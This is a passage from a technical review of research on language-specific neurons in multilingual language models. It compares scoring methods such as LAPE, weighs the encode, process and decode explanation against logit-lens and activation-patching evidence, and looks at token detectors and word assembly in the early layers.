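Under LAPE, the number of language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 falls by three quarters between layer 28 and the final layer. Under the distribution-aware method it falls by only 29%, from 547 to 389, so much of the decline near the output seems to depend on the score. In SmolLM3, the first five layers hold a similar share of these neurons under both methods (12% and 10%), but the early peak moves from layer 4 to layer 0. LAPE finds 243 neurons in layer 4 and 44 in layer 0, while the distribution-aware method finds 44 in layer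 4 and 131 in layer 0. A theory of the clustering therefore shouldn't rely on which early layer has the most language-specific neurons.

#### English

The sign rule matters most for English, for which Tang and colleagues found few neurons. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons that the distribution-aware method finds in Llama 3.1 8B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3 4B have a negative average activation on English text, so a score based on firing rates will miss them. For every other language, the share is at most 9%.

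Correcting for this reduces the gap but doesn't close it. In Llama 3.1, LAPE finds 61 English neurons and 1,057 Indonesian ones, a ratio of about 17. The distribution-aware method finds 188 single-language neurons for English and 915 for Indonesian, a ratio of about five. If we also count neurons that a language shares with one or two others, English still has the fewest (264), followed by Vietnamese (347). English also has the fewest in the other two models. So Tang and colleagues may be partly right that the dominant language needs fewer neurons, although LAPE exaggerates the difference.

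Many of these neurons could also be called "not English" neurons, because they are below zero on English and above zero on the other six languages. The method labels them English by convention, because English is the smaller group. The paper's steering experiments suggest that the negative neurons help to move the output away from English. The paper gives no layer counts for English alone, so it is unclear whether these neurons follow the general pattern.

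#### Gate or full activation

LAPE also depends on measuring the gate alone. The other factor of the activation, x·uⱼ, is positive about as often as it is negative. In every layer of Llama 3.1 and SmolLM3, the product of the two is above zero on 50% of tokens, to within 0.2 percentage points. Its sign therefore contains almost no information about the language, and LAPE scores calculated from it bunch together near the maximum. This is a slight concern because the product is what affects the rest of the network. The distribution-aware method still works on the product, though less well. However, the published layer counts are all for the gate.

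### Scoring by removal

Le and Li (2026) object that activation-based scores confuse a preference for a language with importance for it. The removal-based score of Zhao and colleagues measures importance directly. If h is the vector entering a layer and T(h) is the vector leaving it, the importance of neuron N for a text is

Imp(N) = ‖T₋ₙ(h) − T(h)‖

where T₋ₙ is the layer with that neuron's parameters set to zero and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For a feed-forward neuron at a single token, this is easy to work out. The block's output is a sum of terms aⱼdⱼ, so removing neuron j takes away exactly one term, and the importance is |aⱼ| × ‖dⱼ‖. Unlike LAPE, this score uses the full activation and the length of the output vector, and it treats positive and negative activations alike.

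Zhao and colleagues call a neuron language-specific if its importance reaches a threshold for every text in a corpus of that language. In an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, they found fewer of these neurons in the attention blocks of the middle layers, while the number in the feed-forward blocks stayed about the same throughout. They interpret this to mean that the model reasons in English in its middle layers, using attention, while its feed-forward blocks supply knowledge in many languages.

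This is the clearest case of a method changing the result, because LAPE counts only feed-forward neurons, which show no dip here. It also makes the mix of unit types in Kojima and colleagues' histograms more of a problem. If language-specific attention units are generally less common in the middle layers, a histogram that includes them could be U-shaped even when the feed-forward ones are spread evenly.

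However, I would not read the level curve as evidence that language-specific neurons are spread evenly, because the definition doesn't involve comparing languages. A neuron that is important for every French text counts as a French neuron even if it is equally important for every Chinese text. General-purpose neurons could therefore keep the count level in the middle of the network. Zhao and colleagues argue that the neurons shared with English are not general-purpose, but the score alone does not exclude general-purpose neurons.

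The threshold applies to the absolute size of a change, so the same number can be a large change in one layer and a small one in another, depending on the length of the layer's vectors. For the query and key matrices in attention, Zhao and colleagues also approximate importance by the change in the attention weights rather than the change in the layer's output. The shapes of the two curves are therefore more informative than their relative heights. Tang and colleagues published no layer counts for Mistral 7B, so the level curve could be partly due to the model and not only the score.

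### One cut-off for all layers

Because LAPE ranks the neurons of all layers in a single list, very selective late neurons can push early ones out of the selection, as noted above for the newer models. The filter can also make the selection in one layer depend on neurons in the others. One public implementation, *lsn-analysis / identify.py*, uses the firing rates from all layers together to set the filter, then selects the neurons with the lowest entropy across all layers.

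The number of neurons counted in a layer also depends on the cut-off. A layer with many moderately selective neurons could have almost none counted at 1% but many at 5%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, describes the method as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Tang and colleagues varied the share of selected neurons from 0 to 10% for French, but they reported how removing the neurons affected the model's predictions, not how their distribution across layers changed.

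Taking the most selective 1% of neurons from each layer separately would not solve this, because every layer would then have the same number. Comparing the scores themselves would be better. If the most selective 1% of neurons in layer 3 have a typical LAPE of 0.8 and those in layer 15 have 1.6, then layer 3 is more specialised, regardless of how many neurons either layer contributes to the pooled list. Publishing the full distribution of scores for each layer would be even more useful, and should take almost no extra computation once the firing rates are available.

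### Languages and texts

Whether a neuron counts as language-specific depends on which languages are compared. The neuron in the earlier example, which fires on 60% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 2% of tokens in each of five other languages, had a LAPE of 1.03. Without Japanese in the comparison, its score would be 0.64. Tang and colleagues left Japanese out for BLOOM, so neurons of this kind could qualify as language-specific more easily there than in LLaMA-2.

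The choice can affect some layers more than others because shared neurons are distributed differently from single-language ones. In SmolLM3, only eight of the 279 neurons that the distribution-aware method finds in the first five layers belong to more than one language. In Llama 3.1, the final layer contains a quarter of the shared neurons, compared with 8% of the single-language ones. Adding or removing a closely related language should therefore change the counts in late layers more than those in early layers.

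The texts are a second possible source of bias. The Wikipedias in different languages cover different subjects, so a neuron that responds to articles about local towns, for example, could appear specific to whichever language has the most of them. Kojima and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking their 500 texts per language from PAWS-X and FLORES-200, two datasets of sentences translated into several languages, so the subjects are much the same in each. They still found a late cluster for every language and model, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to be its main cause.

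The type of text also affects the result. *Sharing Matters* used parallel texts in ten languages and still found that the mix of neurons changed across its three tasks. When the model had to recall facts, more neurons were active for only one or some of the languages. In the other two tasks, far more were active for all ten. A neuron's specificity can therefore change with the task, so a profile based on encyclopedia articles may not hold for conversation or arithmetic.

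### The missing comparison

None of these checks shows whether the pattern has anything to do with language. Neurons that respond selectively to any broad property of a text may tend to be in the last layers. One could test this by running LAPE on English text alone, divided into seven topics, such as law, sport and medicine, or seven registers, from legal contracts to casual chat. If topic-specific neurons had the same distribution across layers as language-specific ones, an explanation based on translating between languages would be much less convincing. Running LAPE on seven random parts of the English text would show how much apparent specificity arises by chance.

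None of the studies discussed here ran this test. The study of code models looked at programming languages, but these are not a good substitute because they differ in vocabulary and syntax, as natural languages do. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) comes closer. It applies LAPE to ParsBERT, a model for Persian, first with different languages and then with parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Parts of speech are still an imperfect control because they are properties of single words, not whole texts. ParsBERT is also an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and does not have to continue it, so its last layers have a different function.

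In the language half of that study, though, ParsBERT's language-specific neurons are concentrated in layer 2 and the top layers. Japanese has by far the most, while English, French, German and Turkish have very few or none. The study interprets this as evidence that ParsBERT has many neurons specialised for Japanese tokens. But ParsBERT was built for Persian, so it is unlikely to have developed neurons specifically for Japanese, and these neurons may just be responding to characters that were rare in its training data. If so, a layer profile with peaks near both ends can appear in a model that has barely learned the language.

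## The encode, process and decode explanation

The usual explanation for the two clusters is that a model converts every language into a common form in its first layers, works on the meaning in its middle layers, and converts the result into a particular language in its last layers. Good evidence supports the common form in the middle layers and the late shift towards the output language. The evidence that language-specific neurons carry out the conversion is much weaker, especially for the first layers. In BLOOM 7B, the representations of translations become similar early on, yet LAPE finds almost no language-specific neurons in those layers.

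### The explanation in 2024

Tang and colleagues give two slightly different versions of this explanation. In their introduction, they say the bottom layers move text into the semantic space of a high-resource language such as English, and the top layers project the content into the vocabulary of each language. In their analysis, they describe the destination only as a shared space, and add that mapping text into this space and back out requires extra language-specific neurons at each step.

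Kojima and colleagues suggest that much the same account could explain their histograms. In this account, the first few layers turn the words and syntax of each language into language-independent meanings, the middle layers process these meanings, and the last few turn them back into words and syntax.

In Zhao and colleagues' version, the model converts a query into English, solves the task, and answers in the language of the query. They found no dip in language-specific neurons in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, so they gave those blocks a separate role in the middle stage, supplying multilingual knowledge. This makes the explanation rather hard to refute, because a U-shaped count of language-specific neurons across layers supports it, while a flat count can be accommodated by adding another assumption.

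### The precursor in encoder models

Kojima and colleagues built partly on work about multilingual BERT, a 12-layer encoder trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) investigated why this model can learn a task in one language and perform it in another. They reset two neighbouring layers to random weights, trained the model on a task in one language, and tested it in that language and in others.

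When researchers reset layers 1 and 2 and trained the model to parse English sentences, its score on English fell by 0.96 points, from 88.98, while its average score on the other languages fell by 15.77 points, from 53.23. Resetting layers 11 and 12 made almost no difference to English and slightly improved the other languages. The first layers had evidently learned something during pretraining that matters mainly for transfer between languages. Resetting them lowered the score by 0.91 points on English literature but by 5.82 on French translations of the English test sentences, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the drop.

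Muller and colleagues also compared the model's vectors for parallel sentences. The similarity between English and Russian rose to about 78% at layer 5 and then declined. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers predict the answer.

This account has only two stages, because a parser outputs labels and doesn't have to produce text in any language. Kojima and colleagues added the third stage for decoders, which must produce the next word. Multilingual BERT may have had a version of this stage too, since it was pretrained to fill in missing words. That could be why similarity across languages falls again in layers that contribute little to parsing.

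### From conversion to neuron counts

The argument that leads from this picture to two clusters of neurons has several steps:

1. The French "chien" and the Chinese "狗" both mean "dog", but they enter the model as different tokens with different embeddings.
2. Much of what the model needs next, such as the fact that dogs bark, depends on the meaning and not on the language. Storing it once takes fewer weights than storing it separately for every language.
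3. To use the stored fact, the model has to move both vectors into the same region of the residual stream. The change that achieves this for French words differs from the one for Chinese words.
4. A neuron that contributes to the French change is useful only on French text, so training should make it fire mostly there.
5. Once the vectors are in the shared region, the same neurons can serve every language.
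6. At the end, the model has to choose a French or a Chinese token for "barks", which again requires different changes for different languages.

Language-specific neurons should therefore be common wherever the model converts between a language and the shared space, and rare elsewhere. The table shows what this implies for each part of the network.

| Layers | Language-specific neurons | Vectors of translations | Effect of changing the layers |
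|---|---|---|---|
| First | Many, for the input language | Become more similar | Mainly on understanding a language |
| Middle | Few | Stay similar | On all languages alike |
| Last | Many, for the output language | Move apart | Mainly on producing a language |

The explanation also predicts that a model translating from French to Chinese will use French neurons early and Chinese neurons late. Counts based on monolingual text can't test this, because the input and output are in the same language. If the shared space is close to English, English should need fewer language-specific neurons, which fits the low English counts in LLaMA-2 and Llama 3.1.

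Steps 3 and 4 are the weakest. Attention and neurons that serve several languages could each do part of the conversion. A neuron might also convert a single word and stay inactive for the rest of the language.

### How similar translations are at each layer

Tang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 70B the same questions in several languages to explain its skewed U-shaped neuron curve. They took a vector for each text at each layer and averaged the similarity between vectors over all pairs of languages. The similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, then gradually falls to a low value, roughly the inverse of the neuron curve. They inferred the conversion stages from this inverse relationship.

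Raw similarities can be misleading because two unrelated sentences may also have similar vectors. To correct for this, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, measured the cosine similarity between 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity between sentences that do not match. They did this for each layer of Llama-2, Llama-3, BLOOM and Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. In all four models, translations were more alike than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

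The same pattern appears in more recent models. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) compared exam questions in English with their translations into five languages. In Qwen-3-32B, which has 64 layers, the similarity stays high from layer 6 to layer 55, then falls slightly. Between those layers it is near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. In BLOOM 7B, the similarity rises rapidly in the early layers, stays between 0.97 and 0.99 in the middle, and drops sharply from layer 24, to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. These figures have no baseline for unrelated questions, so the changes between layers are more informative than the absolute values.

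Wu and colleagues call the shared region a semantic hub, after a theory in neuroscience in which one brain area combines information from different senses. They found similar effects for arithmetic, program code, images and sounds. For example, the vector for "5+3" resembles the one for "five plus three", and is closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with other values. They also changed the model's arithmetic by adding a vector made from English number words. A model about to write "4=1+3" instead wrote "4=1+2" and then corrected the sum by adding "+1". The rate of such changes reached 90% or more.

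These results suggest that human languages share the middle layers with other kinds of input. If the argument about converters is right, the first and last layers should also contain neurons specific to digits, code or images. Language-specific neurons would then be one case of a more general pattern.

### The logit lens on the middle layers

Researchers have used the logit lens to decode the shared vectors into tokens, since a high similarity does not show what the vectors represent. Zhao and colleagues decoded every layer of two models on non-English queries and classified the resulting tokens as English or non-English. The tokens were mostly non-English in the first layers, mostly English in the middle and mostly non-English again at the end.

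Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, ran a more controlled version on LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had one obvious next word in an unambiguous language. In one task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives "fleur" (flower), so the model should continue with "花". The other tasks were to repeat a word and to fill a gap in a sentence. For Chinese, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation directly from the lens at each layer.

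On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither "花" nor "flower" has a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The probability of "flower" then rises sharply around the middle and declines, while that of "花" grows slowly, passes that of "flower", and jumps in the last five layers. All three model sizes show a similar pattern.

Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases when the 70B model translates into Chinese. In layers 1 to 40, the entropy of the decoded distribution is about 14 bits. The maximum for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits, so the lens output is close to a random guess. The entropy is only 1 to 2 bits in layers 41 to 70, where English dominates, and stays low in layers 71 to 80, where Chinese dominates.

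They also measured how much of the residual vector points towards tokens at all. If h is the vector and wₜ is the unembedding row of token t, its token energy E is defined by

E² = (mean over t of cos²(h, wₜ)) / (mean over s and t of cos²(wₛ, wₜ))

The numerator measures how closely h lines up with the tokens, and the denominator measures how closely the tokens line up with each other, so a typical token has an energy of 100%. The energy of the residual vector is around 20% until layer 70 and then rises to 30%. So even when the lens gives "flower" a high probability, most of the vector points in directions that have little effect on the decoded token.

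Wu and colleagues extended the result to ordinary text. At each layer of Llama-3, they compared the next Chinese token with its English translation, using 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. They also estimated the overall share of each language in the lens output. The table compares the main results.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, non-English queries | Non-English | English | Non-English | Zhao and colleagues |
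| LLaMA-2 70B, into Chinese | Close to random | English | Chinese | Wendler and colleagues |
| Llama-3 8B, Chinese text | No better than chance | English from layer 17 | Chinese from about layer 31 | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-32B, five languages | English | English | Target language rises after layer 55 | Tamo and colleagues |
| BLOOM 7B, five languages | Mostly the input language | Weaker and variable | Input language recovers after layer 20 | Tamo and colleagues |

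The studies agree fairly well about the last layers but not about the first. When the decoded distribution is almost uniform, the top token means very little, so the non-English tokens that Zhao and colleagues found in the early layers may not represent the language of the query. The BLOOM row may also be unreliable because the logit lens gives implausible predictions for that model. The logit lens results support a late decoding stage but provide almost no evidence about an early encoding stage.

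### English or concepts?

There are two versions of this explanation, which differ over what the middle layers contain. Zhao and colleagues propose that the model works in English there. Wendler and colleagues propose that it works with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English tokens than to those of other languages.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) give the best evidence for the English version in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four large models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the decoded middle layers. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words from Gemma-2-27B, 69% from Mixtral-8x22B, 55% from Llama-3.1-70B and 41% from Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, function words such as "the" and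 "of" rarely did.

Schut and colleagues then steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the residual stream. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from the output language. They argue that if the space were neutral, vectors from all the languages would work about equally well. But when Wu and colleagues changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama-3, vectors made from the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese counterparts.

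These steering results are also compatible with the concept version. A model trained mostly on English may represent concepts more accurately when it reads them in English, which would make a vector built from English text cleaner. The word counts are similarly limited because they record whether the English equivalent appears, but not whether equivalents in other languages do.

There are also clear signs that English matters because of the training data. When Baichuan-2 processes English text, its middle layers decode mainly to Chinese. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that Chinese dominates in a version of LLaMA adapted to Chinese. Tang and colleagues shifted sentence vectors toward a target language by subtracting the average vector of the original language and adding the target's average. In LLaMA-2 70B, the shifted vectors matched the target language's sentences best when the target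 was English. In the largest BLOOM model, several target languages did well, including English and Chinese.

BLOOM is the hardest case for the English version. Wu and colleagues found no dominant language in its middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Translations are still more similar to each other there than unrelated sentences are, so a shared space evidently does not require an internal language that the lens can identify.

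#### Why the lens cannot decide

A small invented example shows why decoded English tokens fit both versions. Let c be a direction for the concept of a flower, e a direction for English and z a direction for Chinese, each of length 1 and all at right angles. Suppose the two unembedding rows are

w(flower) = 3c + 2e

w(花) = 2c + 2z

A middle vector that contains only the concept, h = c, scores 3 for "flower" and 2 for "花". A vector that also has an English component, h = c + e, scores 5 and 2. The lens ranks "flower" first even for the vector with no English component, because the English row has a larger concept component than the Chinese row. This could easily happen in a model trained on far more English than Chinese.

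The lens also does not pick up any part of the vector at right angles to the unembedding rows. The low token energy suggests that much of the vector lies in or near such directions, where the model could store information about grammar, context or the language of the answer. Training a better lens might not help. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it could hide an intermediate step through English.

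Tokenization might also exaggerate the detour through English. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. On the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English word or faster, while in the other languages the English word's probability rose first. Some of the apparent preference for English may therefore occur because the other language lacks a single token for the word.

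A better test would use meanings that another language separates and English does not. French has "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person, and English uses "know" for both. A model that passed through English words would have to recover the difference from context at the end, whereas a model that used a concept space could keep the two meanings separate throughout.

### Moving a concept between languages

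Activation patching copies residual vectors from a run on a source prompt into a run on a target prompt. This directly tests whether the model can use a concept independently of its language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to word translation in LLaMA-2 7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31.

In one setup, the source prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts like this one. The output depended on the layer:

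| Patched layer | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 | "book" in Italian |

The output in layers 12 to 16 combines the concept from one prompt with the language from the other, so the model must store the two at least partly separately. The last position already encodes that the answer should be in Italian by layer 12, but it encodes the concept only around layer 16. This order may depend on the task, because Dumas and colleagues note that Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order for factual recall.

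This complicates the idea that a model removes language information in its early layers and restores it in its late layers. The middle layers have to represent the output language as well as the concept, and they can apparently do so with few language-specific neurons.

A second experiment tested whether concepts are tied to the language of the input. Dumas and colleagues collected the vectors for one concept from prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian). They averaged these vectors and inserted the result at the position of the word to be translated in a French-to-Chinese prompt. Suppose each vector is the sum of a concept part z(C) and a language part z(ℓ). The average is then

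z(C) + (z(ℓ₁) + z(ℓ₂) + … + z(ℓ₅)) / 5

Averaging across languages keeps the concept part and blends the language parts. This average raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, whereas it should have made the translation worse if concept and language were inseparable. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the benefit did not come merely from using more examples. Averaging across languages also improved translation in LLaMA-2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

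This is the strongest evidence that the model uses a shared representation, at least for simple concepts such as "lemon". The experiment rules out separate concepts for each language, but the shared concept could still be English. If the model had turned all five words into the English "lemon" before the relevant layer, their vectors would also agree, and averaging them would work just as well.

Tamo and colleagues summarise Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) as describing multilingual circuits in which English is often the default internal representation. This again suggests a shared space with a bias towards English. I find the concept version of the explanation more convincing overall because it covers both the English-heavy models and BLOOM, but the practical difference may be small for a model like LLaMA-2.

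### Do the selective neurons do the converting?

Even a well-established shared middle would not show that language-specific neurons create it. The inverse match between similarity and neuron counts could arise in the opposite direction, with similar vectors leaving neurons little to distinguish. A neuron's gate depends on the product x·g of its input x and its weights g. If x and y are the vectors for a French text and its Chinese translation, with equal length and cosine similarity s, then

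|x·g − y·g| ≤ ‖x‖ ‖g‖ √(2(1 − s))

The right-hand side is the largest possible difference between the gate's inputs. In BLOOM 7B, the similarity between the averaged English and Arabic vectors is at least 0.97 in the middle layers and falls to 0.36 near the end. The square root rises from at most 0.24 to 1.13, so the possible difference grows more than fourfold. This is only a rough guide because neurons act on single tokens, not averages. But language-specific neurons could become more common simply because the vectors have moved apart, whatever the cause.

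One could check this by applying random gate weights g, instead of the learned ones, to the real residual vectors in each layer and calculating LAPE as usual. If random gates produced the same curve, the neuron counts would mostly reflect how the vectors are arranged. If the learned neurons were much more selective than random ones in the first and last layers, the case for specialised converters would be stronger.

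#### Conversion without selective neurons

BLOOM 7B is a more direct problem for the explanation. Its similarity curve has the early rise that the explanation attributes to encoding, but its early layers have almost no language-specific neurons under LAPE. The prediction for the late layers fits much better, since similarity drops sharply as the neuron counts rise. Llama 3.1 8B also has very few early LAPE neurons, although translations have similar middle-layer vectors in its close relative Llama-3.

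The activity filter might explain part of this, because it excludes neurons that fire on only one word, such as a neuron that turns "chien" into the concept of a dog. The early neurons that LAPE finds probably don't convert individual words. They may mark the text as French or respond to very common properties of French, such as typical word fragments.

In LLaMA-2 70B, the clusters also line up only loosely with the proposed stages. The early cluster is almost entirely in the first four layers, but the lens decodes nothing useful until layer 40. The late cluster begins at layer 48, but the decoded tokens switch to Chinese only at about layer 71. Chinese neurons fit the stages better than language-specific neurons as a whole because they are more concentrated near the end. The hump of French, Spanish and Indonesian neurons around layer 60 falls within the English-dominated phase. However,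 the evidence for that phase comes from translations into Chinese, and the phase may end earlier for other languages.

#### Training one end at a time

In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) tested the proposed stages by teaching LLaMA-2 7B Javanese and Sundanese using 52,000 machine-translated instructions. They trained only the first layers, only the last layers, or equal numbers of layers at both ends, then tested word translation in both directions.

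For translation into the new language, training the last ten layers was enough for high accuracy, while training the first ten brought no improvement. For translation out of the new language, the first layers mattered and the last ones hardly helped. With eight trained layers, placing four at each end worked best and nearly matched full training on word translation. When Salim and colleagues trained eight layers in the centre instead, the model did about as well as an untrained one.

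This is good evidence for separate input and output stages. The comparison between the two ends is somewhat confounded, because Salim and colleagues also trained the embedding matrix with the first layers and the unembedding matrix with the last. Javanese and Sundanese are related languages, so the result may not hold for every new language.

Tamo and colleagues tested the output stage alone by training only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B and the last layer of BLOOM 7B to answer in the language of the question. On mathematics problems with English instructions, the share of Qwen's answers in the correct language rose from 6.8% to 98.6%. When they instead trained randomly chosen layers, Qwen's accuracy on these problems fell from 57% to zero. A drop to zero suggests that the training damaged the model, so this isn't a fair comparison between early and late layers. They also found that the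 middle layers remained just as similar across languages after the training, as expected, since they had frozen those layers.

Both experiments' results can be explained without language-specific neurons, and Salim and colleagues found that the most useful layers to train don't always have the most of these neurons. They ranked the layers of LLaMA-2 7B by the number of neurons that Tang and colleagues had identified for Chinese, French, Indonesian and Spanish, and trained the highest-ranked layers. This worked much less well than training layers at both ends of the model, because the ranking favours the late layers. Some of the early layers that help the model understand a new language, such as layers 3 and 4, have almost no language-specific neurons.

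## The first layers: tokens, scripts and word assembly

An early cluster of language-specific neurons could come from differences in tokens rather than from converting each language into a shared space. The first layers mostly process individual tokens, and different languages use different tokens, especially when their scripts differ. A neuron that responds to Thai fragments will look specific to Thai even if the model has not yet formed a representation of the Thai language. This explanation fits the first layer of LLaMA-2 7B well. Word assembly, the joining of fragments into whole words, explains the early cluster less well because it happens mostly in layers where LAPE finds few language-specific neurons.

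### Detecting tokens without detecting a language

Suppose we run LAPE on Thai, French, Spanish and English, and the model has the four invented neurons below. The Thai fragment "การ" turns verbs into nouns, and "de" means "of" in both French and Spanish.

| The neuron fires on | Thai | French | Spanish | English | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fragment "การ" | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
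| the token "de" | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0.69 |
| any token in Thai script | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| any token in Latin script | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.10 |

None of these neurons represents a language. The two Thai ones get the lowest possible score because no other language in the comparison uses Thai script. The "de" neuron has the same kind of function as the "การ" neuron, but its score is higher because French and Spanish share the token. Adding Portuguese, which also has "de", would raise the score to 1.10.

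Real models contain neurons like the ones for "การ" and "de". Voita and colleagues searched the OPT models for token detectors. They counted a neuron as a detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The 66B model has 5,351 such neurons, and most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together cover more than 10,000.

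*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. The most common type of these neurons responded to a single token and appeared mainly in the first two layers. Some also distinguished a token that forms a whole word from the same letters inside a longer word. The paper describes them as an "extended" embedding, which gives the model more information about each token than the embedding matrix can hold.

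Experiments that delete whole layers support the same conclusion. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 and Pythia models still perform well when any one middle layer is removed, but fail when the first is removed. They infer that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. In Pythia this is almost true by design, because each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel. The first layer's neurons therefore receive only the current token's embedding, so any language preference they have must come from individual tokens.

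#### How broad the detectors must be

But single-token detectors cannot explain the LAPE counts, because no single token is common enough for a neuron that detects only that token to pass the activity filter. Of the four invented neurons, only the two that respond to a whole script would pass. Kojima and colleagues' average-precision score has no such filter, so narrower detectors could contribute to the early clusters they found.

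Script alone doesn't explain all of the early neurons in LLaMA-2 either. English shares the Latin alphabet with French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, so a neuron that responds to Latin letters would fire for all five languages. Yet 42% of the English neurons that Tang and colleagues found in the 70B model are in the first two layers. These neurons might respond to how the text is divided into tokens. For example, LLaMA-2's tokenizer leaves more words whole in English than in other languages, so they might respond to whole words that follow a space.

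Many real neurons in the early layers also respond to a wider mix of phrases than the invented ones. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in Pythia that respond to 21 compound expressions, such as "social security". Many neurons seemed to be almost perfect detectors, but tests on more text showed that they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The model could still identify "social security" by adding up the activations of three such neurons, because each fired on different unrelated phrases. A neuron that responds to a mixture of phrases from several languages would have a high LAPE even if some of those phrases were distinctive of one language, so LAPE could miss some language-specific processing in the early layers.

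The same study compared neurons' activations on the same token in different contexts and found some that depend more on the context than on the token, including one for French. One neuron in the 1B model fires on "return" only in Go code. These context neurons were mostly in the middle layers. If that holds for other models, early neurons respond to French tokens, and neurons that detect French from context come later.

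#### Detection and conversion together

A token detector can also help convert a language into the shared space. For over 80% of the token detectors in OPT, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream points away from the tokens that trigger it. A neuron that fires on "chien" and subtracts part of the "chien" vector would make the word's representation less French at the next layer. Token detection is therefore compatible with the encode, process and decode explanation, but a token detector's firing pattern can't be used as evidence that the model has identified the language.

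### Joining fragments into words

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, so the early layers also have to recover the words. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took LLaMA-2 7B's vector for the last fragment of a word and inserted it into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced about 64% of split words. For about 23%, no layer's vector worked, perhaps because the model does not represent them as words.

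Feed-forward blocks are important for assembling words from tokens. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", deleted the feed-forward updates that matched the complete word, and then looked for that word in the vector for "ing". The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little effect.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the start of word assembly more precisely. They artificially split single-token English words and measured how closely the last fragment's late-layer vector matched the intact word's. LLaMA-2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or" but fails to reconstruct "error" from "err" and "or". Busigin and Pinter copied parts of the successful run into the failed one to see which parts made the difference.

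Layer 1 is the second layer here, since numbering starts at zero. Copying the attention output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between the runs, while copying anything from layer 0 had no effect. For pairs that share their first fragment and differ in the last, such as the splits of "folder" and "food", copying the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. Attention evidently brings in information about the first fragment, and the feed-forward block combines it with the second.

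#### Where assembly meets the neuron counts

The early cluster in LLaMA-2 7B is mostly in the first layer, one layer before word assembly starts. At that point, the vector for a word's last fragment apparently contains little about the earlier fragments, so the neurons there probably respond mainly to the current token, like an extension of the embedding. In LLaMA-2 70B, the cluster peaks in the second layer and could overlap with word assembly, but Busigin and Pinter did not test that model.

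Word assembly should matter more for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces. Kaplan and colleagues note that some languages need up to 13 times as many tokens as English for equivalent text. Words with more pieces also take more layers to assemble. In LLaMA-2 7B, two-piece words were 80% of the way to a successful reconstruction by the third layer, and six-piece words by the seventh. The middle pieces pass information towards the last one, each about one layer later than the piece before it.

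Splitting words into small fragments could also make a general-purpose neuron look language-specific. Suppose a neuron fires on 80% of word fragments and 5% of whole words, in any language. If 90% of Thai tokens and 20% of English tokens are fragments, it will fire on 72.5% of Thai tokens and 20% of English ones, solely because the tokenizer splits Thai more finely.

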